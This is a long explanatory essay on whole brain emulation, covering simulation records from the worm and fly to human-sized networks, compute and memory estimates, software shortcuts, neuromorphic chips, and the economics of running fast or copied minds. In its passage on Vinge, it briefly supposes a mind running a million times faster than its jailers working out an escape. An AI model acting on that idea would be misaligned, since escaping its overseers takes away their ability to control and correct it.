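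The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex in a resting state. The model's cells and connections come from the institute's databases, which combine measurements from many mice. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, says the model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, and that better versions would need far more data than anyone has. He told GeekWire that the project showed such simulations are technically feasible, though that does not make the model complete or accurate.

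| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Hardware | Time for one second of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | Spiking | 27 processors | 50 days |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Spiking | 1.57 million cores | 26 minutes |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Spiking | 82,944 processors | 40 minutes |
| Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Spiking | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 seconds |
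| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Spiking | 32 graphics chips | 15 seconds |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartments | 145,728 nodes | 32 seconds |
| LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Spiking | 11.2 million cores | Not reported |

Between 2005 and the Fudan run, the slowdown for a human-sized network fell by a factor of about 66,000, though the later network had only a twentieth as many synapses. Supercomputers have delivered much of what forecasters expected, but this has not made the models copies of anyone's brain.

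The record also makes the hardware look slightly more capable than it is. Izhikevich's computer regenerated its wiring instead of storing it, and Feng and colleagues have a modern version of this method, which recomputes a neuron's synapses from a random seed each time the neuron fires. In a test on just under 1% of the brain, it cut memory use to 22% of the original. But it works only because the wiring is random and the synapses never change. A scanned brain's wiring does not come from a random seed, so an emulation would have to store it and keep updating the synapse strengths as the brain learned. Golosio and colleagues list efficient loading of a complete connectome from a file as future work, and nobody running networks of this size has needed it yet.

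### Why nobody has emulated the worm

The roundworm C. elegans has 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 electrical ones. Biologists think that most of its neurons signal with smooth voltage changes instead of spikes, so a model has to update every connection at every step. With 10,000 steps a second and ten operations per update, that comes to about

(302 + 5,600) × 10^4 × 10 ≈ 6 × 10^8 FLOPS.

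This much computing cost about $250 at the 2007 price in the roadmap's formula. Models that divide each neuron into compartments need more computing, but Zanichelli and colleagues judge that consumer hardware is easily enough to simulate the worm.

According to a 2008 passage reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation*, there was no apparent obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate immediately, and large-scale simulation would most likely be limited by computing power and money for scanning facilities. Eighteen years later, there is still no faithful emulation of the worm, for reasons that have very little to do with computing power.

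The famous wiring map is part of the problem, because it combines images of five animals, including a larva and a male, and so doesn't describe any single worm. Worms are unusually alike, but 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two of the same age and sex. Researchers have since mapped individual worms, but nobody knows how much these differences in wiring affect behaviour.

A complete map would still leave most of a model's values unknown. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that only a few of the worm's neurons and ion channels have been directly measured electrically. Modellers also don't know the strength and timing of most synapses, so they borrow values from related channels in other species or tune the unknowns until the output looks right.

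Some signals do not follow the wiring. The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift from one neuron to others it has no synapse with. In 2023, Randi and colleagues switched on neurons one at a time with light and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The flow of signals often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, partly because of this signalling outside synapses. No worm simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides.

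OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, simulated a worm at levels from ion channels to the whole body. The simulated worm can make basic crawling movements. Its neurons drive its muscles, but in the version the 2025 review describes, the body sends no signals back to the neurons, so the worm cannot adjust to what it touches or smells.

A Chinese project, BAAIWorm, closed that loop in 2024. It divides each of 136 of the worm's neurons into fine compartments, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards food as a real one does. The team checked five neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then used an optimiser to set the properties of the synapses so that the network's overall activity matched recordings, without requiring each synapse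 to match what biologists know about its transmitter.

Because of this last step, the zigzag is weaker evidence than it looks. Many settings of the synapses could produce the same path, and an optimiser needs to find only one of them. By the 2008 definitions, a model that produces the right movement from the wrong internal causes is a simulation rather than an emulation. BAAIWorm's fit to recorded neural activity is evidence in its favour, but the real test would be to silence a neuron that was not used in the fitting and see whether the model and a living worm change in the same way.

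The clearest measurement of the data shortage comes from Simeon and colleagues (2024), who trained artificial neural networks to predict the worm's neural activity from recordings alone, with no biology built in. They pooled data from 284 worms, and their best predictions held up for roughly 20 steps of 0.7 seconds. In the type of network that made best use of extra data, each doubling of the data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57. Extending the forecast to 180 steps, about two minutes, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. This figure is rough because it extrapolates the trend well beyond the existing data, but it suggests that longer forecasts would require many more worms and much more microscope time, while the computing involved is trivial.

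Another, more mundane explanation is that very few people have tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation of any kind. Worm data are scattered across laboratories in different formats, and no single laboratory has all the necessary skills. In 2023 a group led by Gal Haspel proposed using thousands of hours of experiments with light to measure how every neuron responds to every input, which would supply much of what modellers are missing. The worm's history is therefore poor evidence that emulation is impossible, though it does show that a wiring map and a fast computer are not enough.

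### The fly

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but its wiring map has proved more useful on its own. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly's brain based on the FlyWire connectome, the map of a female brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) gives the model's size as about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Using the formula above and the same ten operations per update, such a network needs only about 10^10 FLOPS, a small fraction of what one graphics card can do.

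In this very simple model, every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same electrical properties. It adds up its inputs while its voltage leaks back towards rest, and fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection. Software predicts each neuron's transmitter, which determines whether its spikes excite or inhibit the neurons that receive them. The modellers had only to choose an overall scale for synaptic strength.

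To test the model, they switched on its sugar-sensing neurons and looked at which others fired. The activity reached the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. They then silenced the model's neurons one by one to find which ones this response depended on, and compared the results with experiments that switched the same cells on or off in living flies. The model identified neurons that take part in feeding and predicted how sweet and bitter tastes interact. When they stimulated touch sensors on the antennae instead, the known circuit for grooming the antennae became active. Unlike BAAIWorm, the model had not been tuned to reproduce these behaviours, so its successes are evidence that wiring carries much of the information in such circuits.

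Feeding and grooming are favourable cases, however, because in both a signal passes through only a few layers of neurons from a sensor to a muscle. The model is also silent until somebody stimulates it, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. Switching on a neuron that quiets others has no visible effect in the silent model, because no other neurons are firing. The model also omits electrical synapses, neuromodulators and the shapes of the neurons. It can't reproduce, for example, the way hunger changes how readily a fly feeds.

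In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company working on brain emulation, presented a brain model of this kind linked to a simulated fly body that walked, groomed itself and fed. The FlyWire map lacks the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that coordinate the legs. The brain model could therefore trigger an action or steer, but separate control software had to work out the individual leg movements, and that software is mostly why the walk looks convincing.

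Critics also pointed out that the simulated fly cannot learn. Its synapses keep their initial strengths, so it can never come to avoid a smell that preceded a shock, as living flies quickly do. Faster chips would not fix this, because updating 50 million synapses takes little computation. The programmer would need the learning rules, which no connectome contains. A future version could replace the borrowed leg control with the fly's own nerve cord wiring, taken from the male fly's map, but it would still lack those rules.

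### Where computing becomes the limit again

Missing measurements have limited models of the worm and the fly, and more computing power helps only indirectly. Fitting a model means running it thousands of times with different settings, and a model that learns has to run for long stretches of simulated time. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports a standard model of a small patch of cortex running 22.7 times faster than real time. At that speed a simulated day takes about an hour, so researchers can already run long experiments at this scale.

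A mouse brain is near the limit of what current hardware can simulate in real time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a spiking model of all 70 million neurons would need about 10^14 FLOPS and one to two terabytes of memory. A single recent graphics chip is fast enough but holds at most 288 gigabytes, so the model would need four to seven chips to fit in memory. Communication between chips makes the task harder in practice. The macaque visual model has less than a tenth as many neurons, yet it ran 15 times slower than real time on 32 older chips. A model of the mouse cortex alone, with each neuron divided into compartments, used nearly all of the Fugaku supercomputer and ran 32 times slower than real time.

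With a slowdown of 15 or 32 times, a minute of brain activity takes 15 or 32 minutes to compute, and researchers can still easily compare it with a minute of recordings. But simulating a month of a mouse's learning would take more than a year, or closer to three with compartments. Nobody expects a complete mouse connectome before the 2030s, so computers have some time to improve before their speed delays the research.

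How close computers are to emulating a human brain depends heavily on the level of detail. Spiking models already run at human size, but with too few synapses and no learning, and the Fudan model runs at about 1/65 of normal speed. LineShine has about 13,000 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the roadmap's 8,000-terabyte version with all 10^15 synapses if programmers could keep to 8 bytes per synapse. At that level of detail, computers are still too slow by a factor of perhaps a hundred or so, while researchers have thoroughly traced only about a hundred neurons of human cortex.

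Simulating neurons with compartments takes far more computing. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, 1,800 times as many as the mouse model run on Fugaku. If computing time grew in proportion, and the memory sufficed, Fugaku would take about 16 hours to simulate one second of activity. Real-time speed would require a machine roughly 12,000 times as fast as LineShine, if the simulation ran as inefficiently as it did on Fugaku. The speed of the top supercomputer has grown tenfold every 5.4 years since 2008, and at that rate such a machine would arrive in about 2048. The true requirement is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out the rest of the brain and the mouse model has only about 2,900 synapses per neuron.

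Arkhipov expects a model of a macaque brain, with six billion neurons, could already fit on Fugaku. By the same scaling, each second of brain activity would take about six hours to simulate. A laboratory could use such a model to study a brief response to a flash of light, but simulating learning would take too long.

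## Can better software run the same brain on less computing?

Sandberg and Bostrom had too little historical data to measure how fast brain simulation programs were improving, so they assumed in their forecast that the programs would never improve. They called this a conservative choice, but said computing power would probably become "irrelevant as a limiting factor" if modellers found reliable methods whose computing needs grew more slowly than the size of the brain.

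A human brain has about a thousand times as many synapses as a mouse brain. If the computing a model needs grows in proportion to its synapses, a human model needs a thousand times as much as a mouse model. If it grew with the square root of the number of synapses, a human model would need only about 32 times as much, and a laboratory that could run a mouse brain would be close to running a human one. Nobody has a method that achieves this while keeping every neuron in the model, but programmers have found ways to reduce the computing by fixed factors, some of them very large.

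### Skipping idle synapses

The roadmap's spiking model updates every synapse at every step, even when no spike has arrived. Between spikes, the effect of a simple synapse fades along a known curve, so a program can ignore the synapse until the next spike arrives and then calculate how far the effect has faded. If each neuron fires once a second, this cuts synapse updates from 10^18 to about 8.6 × 10^14 a second, and the data the machine has to move from 8 × 10^18 to about 7 × 10^15 bytes a second.

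For synapses this simple, skipping changes nothing in the result. Most large simulations already do it, so the speeds they report include the saving.

A fully event-driven program also skips idle neurons. It keeps a queue of future spikes and jumps from one to the next. This saves little computing in a densely connected brain, as Sandberg and Bostrom explain. A neuron with 10,000 inputs, each firing once a second, receives a spike every tenth of a millisecond on average, which is about the length of an ordinary time step. The program therefore updates the neuron as often as before and also has to manage the queue. Electrical synapses greatly increase the computing required, because they link the voltages of two cells continuously.

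Programmers can also reduce the traffic between processors. In 2007, a group at IBM bundled all the spikes travelling from one processor to another into a single message. With this change and faster synapse updates, they ran 8 million simple neurons with 6,300 synapses each on 4,096 processors, only ten times slower than real time.

### Storing less

Regenerating connections from a random seed saves a great deal of memory, but it cannot reproduce the wiring of a particular brain. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of attempts to speed up a much smaller model, which covers the cortex beneath a square millimetre of the brain's surface. A program running this model can give every synapse within a population of neurons the same average strength and generate the connections as it needs them. It then has far less memory to read, and still gets the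 same correlations between neurons. But those correlations describe populations, and if a person's memories lie in the differences between synapses, averaging the strengths erases those memories.

An emulation could still compress its data. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates, based on the geometry of neural wiring, that a synapse holds about 3 to 5 bits of information, while their spiking model uses 64 bits per synapse. At 5 bits each, 10^15 synapses would take 625 terabytes instead of 8,000. At the memory price of late 2026, that would cost about $9.5 million instead of $122 million. However, the program would have to unpack the data constantly, and 5 bits might not capture everything that affects how a synapse behaves.

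Lower numerical precision saves memory too, but a neuron's voltage can get stuck if the program rounds every small change down to zero. Rounding at random avoids this. Suppose each step should add 0.1 millivolts and the smallest change the program can store is 0.4. The program adds 0.4 on a randomly chosen quarter of the steps and nothing on the others, so the voltage rises at the right average rate. This adds noise, which should do little harm if it is smaller than the neuron's own noise. Learning is riskier, because a synapse may change by much less than one part in 256 at a time, and the rounding noise could build up over years.

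Replacing 64-bit numbers with 8-bit ones reduces memory and traffic at most eightfold. The roadmap's memory estimates already use one byte for each changing quantity, so they include this saving.

### Chips built for spikes

Specialised chips are hardware, but like the software methods above, they can run an existing model more efficiently without any new knowledge of the brain. Senk and colleagues' circuit became the standard test for these chips. It has about 77,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses, and simulating one second of its activity took several minutes in 2014.

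| Year | Hardware | Time for one second of activity | Energy per spike delivered to a synapse (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 seconds | 4.4 |
| 2018 | Ordinary processors, 12 servers | 2.5 seconds | 9.9 |
| 2018 | One graphics chip | 1.8 seconds | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 second | 0.60 |
| 2022 | Ordinary processors, 2 servers | 0.53 seconds | 0.48 |
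| 2023 | One newer graphics chip | 0.27 seconds | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 boards | 0.05 seconds | 0.048 |

SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, connects thousands of small, low-power processors through a network designed to carry spikes. neuroAIx uses reconfigurable chips and simulates the brain circuit 20 times faster than real time. Ordinary processors take longer just to pass messages between servers than neuroAIx takes to run the whole simulation.

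SpiNNaker shows the clearest software gain in the table. In a year it became 20 times faster on twice as many boards of the same kind, a tenfold improvement per board. But its designers had always meant it to run in real time, and the earlier program had distributed the neurons badly. Better software let the machine run at a speed its hardware could already support, so this gain can't be repeated.

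On ordinary processors and graphics chips, new software and new hardware arrived together, so Senk and colleagues could not separate their effects. Speed on those machines rose roughly in line with the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Better chips alone could explain that if the programs were adapted to use them, so the table is weak evidence for a separate trend of improving algorithms.

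Faster simulation also makes new experiments possible. According to *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), the SpiNNaker team ran the circuit for 12 hours at a time, long enough to study slow changes.

BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, goes further by using analog circuits whose voltages physically behave like a neuron's. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) reports the most synaptic events per second that its authors know of for a network this complex. Each circuit runs at a fixed pace, so a larger network takes no more time to run, provided it fits on the hardware. But engineers cannot easily change the neuron model once the chip is built. The developers suggest testing network designs on ordinary computers and reserving the analog machine for long runs.

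It is hard to know how far these results would carry over to a whole brain. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) gives one reason for optimism, which is that larger networks are less densely connected and so easier to simulate for their size. But longer distances also mean more communication between machines. Even if neuroAIx's energy use per delivered spike stayed the same, a human brain would need

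8.6 × 10^14 × 0.048 × 10^-6 ≈ 41 million watts

to run in real time. That is about the power LineShine draws, and two million times what a living brain uses.

### Simpler neurons

A program can also save computing by doing less work for each neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of charged particles through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. Izhikevich's model, which has only two variables, takes 13. By his count, it can reproduce 21 features of how real neurons fire, compared with 19 for Hodgkin–Huxley.

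The apparent 90-fold reduction in computing depends on the time step. Zanichelli and colleagues cite later tests in which the simpler model behaved differently as the step changed, and needed hundreds or even thousands of operations per millisecond for high accuracy. Studies disagree about which neuron model needs the least computing for a given accuracy.

Both models also treat the neuron as a single point. Real neurons have branches, called dendrites, that can combine signals in complicated ways before the signals reach the cell body. The roadmap allows for about 10,000 compartments per neuron to represent this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough in many situations. If five were enough everywhere, and the computing needed fell in proportion, the roadmap's estimate of 10^22 FLOPS for electrical compartments would fall to 5 × 10^18.

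Another approach is to train an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed neuron model. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London did this for one large cortical cell. The network needed five to eight layers to predict the cell's spikes to the millisecond. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer was enough. So most of the difficulty came from what those receptors do in the dendrites.

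A network that deep may save little computing. With five million adjustable numbers, each used in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, it would take 10^10 operations a second per neuron, a tenth of the roadmap's allowance. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with slowly fading memory built in, which matched the same cell model with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers. By the same calculation, 100 billion such neurons would need about 2 × 10^18 FLOPS, roughly 5,000 times less than the roadmap's figure for compartments.

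If the replacement sends the same spikes as the original cell under all conditions, the brain model is still an emulation at the level of whole neurons. But both groups imitated a computer model of a neuron, not a recorded neuron, and the synapses in that model did not learn. A brain has many types of neuron, and each type would need its own training data. A network trained on a cell in one chemical state may also fail when dopamine changes how the cell responds, because the network has no ion channels for the dopamine to act on.

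### Modelling at a coarser level

The largest savings come from leaving out a whole level of detail. Moving from level 5, electrical compartments, to level 4, simple spiking neurons, cuts the roadmap's estimate from 10^22 FLOPS to 10^18. On its two price trends, that is worth 15 or 26 years of hardware progress. Both models have about 10^15 parts, but the compartment model takes about 100 times as many operations to update each part and ten times as many steps per second. (Those figures give a factor of 1,000. The printed factor of 10,000 includes the arithmetic slip at level 4.)

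A coarser model of the brain counts as an efficiency gain only if it is still the same mind. This requires scale separation, meaning that the brain's larger-scale behavior can be predicted without simulating the finer details. If the electrical events inside a dendrite affect which spikes a neuron sends, and no simple rule captures how, the coarser model leaves out some of the person's thinking.

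In *Your Mind Will Not Be Uploaded* (2014), the physicist Richard Jones argues that an emulation would need molecular detail because the basic unit of computation in the brain is the molecule. Engineers designed computers so that their logic is cleanly separated from their electronics, and he sees no reason why evolution would have built such a separation into a brain. He also notes that bacteria, which have no neurons, process information with molecules.

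Some of the biology in the roadmap supports him. About 200 chemical species take part in changing the strength of a synapse. Some are present in such small numbers that chance affects the outcome, so an average concentration can be misleading. Lasting changes also require neurons to switch genes on and off, and in 2008 nobody knew whether a model could leave that out.

Sandberg and Bostrom answer that much of this chemistry may be redundant. Many reactions may serve the same few functions, such as starting and maintaining a change in a synapse, and this duplication would make the synapse more reliable. A model would then need to reproduce only the functions. Where chance matters, modeling the statistics of the molecules may be enough, without tracking each one. Defenders of emulation such as the economist Robin Hanson add that evolution did have a reason to separate the levels, because a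 neuron could not pass on signals reliably if they depended on every random collision in the cell.

Simple rules have already replaced complicated chemistry in some cases. When a synapse fires repeatedly, its effect weakens and then recovers. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a model treating the synapse as a store that empties and refills fits the measurements well. They also cite Holler and colleagues (2021), who found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. The fly model built by Shiu and colleagues used identical, very simple neurons and predicted feeding circuits.

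These successes mostly concern signals lasting milliseconds to seconds. Jones's argument is harder to dismiss for learning over days and years, where the simple rules do worse. For example, the basic rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the order of two spikes fails when spikes come in bursts.

Even if molecules matter, an emulation may not have to simulate them while it runs. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest simulating a few ion channels atom by atom and using the results to set the rules of a model that needs less computing. Such simulations usually cover less than a millionth of a second, while a channel can take milliseconds to open, so even this limited use is difficult.

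Updating slow-changing substances less often could also reduce the computing needed, a saving that the roadmap left out. Its level 6 estimate of 10^25 FLOPS assumes that 100 substances in every compartment are updated 10,000 times a second. Suppose 90 of them change so slowly that one update a second is enough. The estimate then falls to about 10^24 FLOPS, nearly all of it for the ten fast substances, so updating the other 90 even less often would save almost nothing.

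### Stanford's digital brain

Coarser models need less computing, but building them requires more understanding of the brain. To build the coarsest ones, a modeller would have to know what each brain region computes. Nobody knows this, so some researchers train an AI model to predict what the brain does without first working out how it does it.

Stanford University announced the most ambitious project of this kind in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train a model on it. The main donors are the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary. Stanford has not disclosed the budget.

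Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, answer memory questions and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI scanner locates their brain activity to about a millimetre, and separate magnetic recordings time it to about a millisecond. The institute hypothesises that a model matching both kinds of recording, and the person's behaviour, will reveal activity in finer detail than either recording contains. It hopes this detail will rival that of recordings made inside the brain.

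Some evidence supports this hope. Stanford Medicine (2025) described a model of mouse visual cortex that could predict responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on, and even infer anatomical features of neurons. But that model learned from recordings of individual neurons. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains thousands of neurons, and an MRI scanner measures their combined effect on blood oxygen. The Fudan group's full-sized network gave much the same MRI signals as one with 1/430 as many neurons, so very different circuits can fit the same scans. Stanford's team plans to test its model on conditions left out of the training. To test the hypothesis about finer detail, the team would also need recordings from inside human brains, such as those doctors take from some epilepsy patients.

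Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents a similar model, which it also calls a digital twin, that predicts how the brain responds to almost any sight or sound.

Even if such a model predicted every scan correctly, it would be a simulation under the 2008 definitions, because training can lead it to the right output by steps no brain uses. It can need far less computing than an emulation, but that is little evidence that better software can run a brain more efficiently, because the model isn't running the same mind.

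### What limits the savings

Better software can reduce the computing an emulated person's thoughts require or make them run faster, but it must leave the thoughts themselves unchanged, which limits how much it can save. If spikes carry the signals, the program has to deliver the ones that matter, and it has to store whatever makes one person's synapses different from another's. The number of spikes and the amount of stored data both grow with the size of the brain. The known methods that avoid this growth replace individual neurons with averages. These can reproduce the overall activity of the cortical circuit but would lose what distinguishes one person from another.

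Researchers also have to find out which shortcuts are safe. Sandberg and Bostrom propose building a reference model at the finest possible resolution, then removing detail until its behaviour noticeably changes. This means running the most computationally demanding version first. Current hardware may already be able to do that for a fly. The spiking model of a fly's brain needs about 10^10 FLOPS, so a version 10,000 times as demanding would need 10^14, which a single modern graphics chip can provide. However, the measurements needed for such a model do not exist yet, and a shortcut that is safe in a fly could still fail in human cortex, where neurons are larger and have more elaborate dendrites.

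## What can faster running and copying gain, and where do the gains stop?

A laboratory with a thousand times the computing power needed to emulate one engineer could run her a thousand times faster, or run a thousand copies of her at normal speed. Either way, it would get a thousand hours of her thinking for every hour that passes, but she would be no smarter. How useful those hours are depends on the job. Nearly all of them may help her prove a theorem, but hardly any will help if she is waiting for cells to grow in a dish.

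### Vinge's fast dog

In *Technological Singularity*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguishes thinking faster from thinking better. He imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. Even with very little access to the outside, the prisoner could surely work out an escape within some years of his own time. (Three years for him would be about a minute and a half for the jailers.) Vinge calls this advantage "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster, though he finds it hard to say what else it would involve. He asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

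He clearly expects the answer to be no. A faster dog would learn sooner where the food is, but it would still think like a dog. However, a dog cannot write down what it has worked out or build on an earlier dog's notes, as people do all the time. The example therefore shows that speed is not always enough, but leaves open how far speed could take a mind that keeps notes.

Bostrom later called a system that does what a human does, only much faster, a "speed superintelligence". Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the best-known passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. At 10,000 times normal speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. If a friend of the 10,000-fold mind dropped a teacup, the cup would take hours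 to reach the carpet, long enough to order a new one, read a couple of papers and have a nap. (Bostrom's cup falls too slowly. From a height of one metre it would land in 0.45 seconds, or about 75 minutes for the fast mind, so the nap would have to be short.)

### What speed costs

According to *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), the cost of running a brain emulation, or "em", is roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. A brain's billions of slow cells all work at once, so an owner can speed up an em by buying more processors and having each one simulate fewer neurons.

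*Scales*, a chapter of that book, explains where the figure of a million comes from. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is between a million and 300 million times faster. A neuron also takes at least 20 milliseconds to react to its inputs, while the fastest known circuits switch about 10 billion times as quickly. If a program could work out whether a neuron fires in 10,000 of those switching cycles, the emulation would run

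10^10 / 10^4 = 10^6

times faster than a brain. The chapter adds that energy and cooling could lower the limit.

Ordinary chips lower the limit on speed considerably. LineShine's processors run at 1.55 gigahertz, so 10,000 cycles take them about 6.5 microseconds. An emulated neuron would then run about 3,100 times faster than a living one, but only if every neuron had its own processor and that processor never waited for memory. Distance also limits speed. Suppose a signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross a living brain. In an emulation running a million times faster, it would have to cross in 10 nanoseconds, and at half the speed of light it would travel only 1.5 metres in that time. A machine that fills a hall therefore could not run a brain at that speed, however many processors it had.

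Present simulations are far below these limits. The Fudan group's human-sized network ran at about 1/65 of normal speed, so it would have to become about 65,000 times faster to reach a thousand times normal speed. Power would also be a problem. Simulating a human brain in real time on hardware like neuroAIx would take 41 megawatts. At a thousand times that speed, it would take 41 gigawatts, roughly the output of 40 large nuclear reactors.

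If cost is proportional to speed, a faster em does the same amount of thinking per dollar, only sooner. Hanson therefore considers it a myth that faster ems would do much for economic growth. In his account, growth comes mainly from factories that can make workers as quickly as they make machines, letting the economy double every few weeks.

Ems would pay for speed mostly to keep up with other people. Hanson expects a typical em to run at a thousand times human speed, which he calls a kilo-em. A 50-year career at that speed takes 18 days, so it would be nearly over before the economy doubled. At a hundred times human speed, the same career takes six months, and the job would probably change beyond recognition before the worker retired. Managers and programmers would run faster than most, because a faster worker can coordinate more tasks. Ems would usually run faster during leisure than at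 work. Since ems who talk to one another need similar speeds, Hanson expects speeds to cluster, with each common speed about eight times the next slower one.

Retired ems could run very slowly and cheaply, but they would still cost something, because even a mind that hardly runs takes up memory. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives Hanson's middle estimate of the slowest practical speed as a ten-billionth of human speed. A mind running that slowly since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

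(Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived, which left plenty of work for ems. AI has since advanced far more quickly than emulation, so his forecasts of em jobs and wages look shaky. The arithmetic of speed does not depend on them.)

### Waiting for the world

A fast mind still has to wait for anything that happens outside its computer. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on such things, and s the speed of the mind. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

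1 / (f + (1 − f) / s).

Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the project's time is outside experiment and the mind runs 1,000 times faster, the factor is

1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 9.9.

Suppose a drug project takes five years, and the researcher spends six months of it waiting for cells to grow. At a thousand times normal speed, she finishes her four and a half years of work in about 40 hours, but the project still takes about six months. Running her at a million times normal speed would save only another day and a half. For a thousandfold speedup of the researcher to make the whole project a hundred times faster, waiting would have to take up less than about 0.9% of the original five years.

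Waiting would also feel longer to a faster mind. A network delay of 100 milliseconds, which most people barely notice, would feel like 100 seconds to a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours. A human colleague's two-second pause before answering would feel like 33 minutes, and a ten-hour absence overnight would feel like more than a year. Hanson calculates that emulations running at this speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. Light travels that distance and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which would feel to them like a tenth of a second, about a human reaction time. For minds a million times faster than ours, the limit would be 15 metres.

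Faster minds can reduce the share of work that depends on the outside world, though. A researcher with a thousand years to think can plan her experiments better and get more out of old data. If slow instruments hold up the work, people have a strong reason to build faster ones. Hanson suggests that a kilo-em's natural robot body would be about a millimetre tall, because limbs that small can keep up with its mind. Many laboratories close at night, which suggests that people currently limit the work there more than equipment does. But particle accelerators and large telescopes run to full schedules, so faster physicists and astronomers would mainly have a longer wait. Biologists cannot speed up cells much either, however well they plan.

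Outside delays also weaken the argument Chalmers calls the "speed explosion", which dates back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose chip designers need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers, and the designers themselves run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and the total never passes four years. Chalmers notes that physics would stop the process somewhere, but factories would slow it much earlier. Suppose a tenth of the first two years is spent building the chips, and that part never gets faster. Ten doublings then take 5.6 years, and every later one takes at least ten weeks. Speed could still grow about a thousandfold every two years from then on, but that is ordinary exponential growth, so it would never become infinite at a finite date.

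### Centuries of subjective life

A mind running at a thousand times normal speed would live through a century every five weeks, and nobody knows what that would do to a copy of a human brain.

Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so that ems can no longer compete with younger ones after a few subjective centuries. Three hundred years pass in under four months for a kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed, and in about two and a half hours at a million times human speed. By this estimate, Bostrom's emulation, which does a millennium of work in a working day, would become uncompetitive before the day was half over. Vinge thought that a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He also thought that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.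 At a million times human speed, these two guesses do not fit together well, since three thousand subjective years would take only 26 hours of outside time.

There is very little evidence to choose between them. No one has lived even 150 years, and the oldest people had brains that were physically wearing out, which an emulated brain need not do. So we cannot use their cases to separate the effects of long experience from those of old cells.

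An owner could get around a mind's ageing by restarting it from an earlier saved copy. The restarted mind would lack whatever its predecessor had learned since that copy was saved, and would have to catch up by reading the predecessor's notes. If each mind lasted 250 years and spent its first ten catching up, that would take only 4% of its time. Human scientists already make progress with much shorter careers and much longer schooling. An ageing limit of a few centuries would therefore slow a fast project fairly little, provided its knowledge could be written down.

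### Train once, copy many times

Copying saves the most time when training is slow. Suppose it takes 20 years to turn a bright emulated student into a leading surgeon. If the owner makes a million copies of her, the training averages ten and a half minutes per surgeon. Each copy is ready as soon as there is a computer to run her on, and in a hardware overhang that computer would already exist.

Hanson expects most em work to be done by "spurs", temporary copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire when the day is over. Many would do a single task lasting about an hour. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. Leaving out sleep and leisure would save about that much, since an ordinary em who works 12 hours a day also needs a computer for the other 12. But a spur's owner loses whatever the spur learns from the task, so spurs suit routine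 work better than work that builds skill.

None of this helps with a job nobody knows how to do. A million copies of the surgeon can perform a million operations at once, but each copy is only as skilled as the original.

### Picking the best

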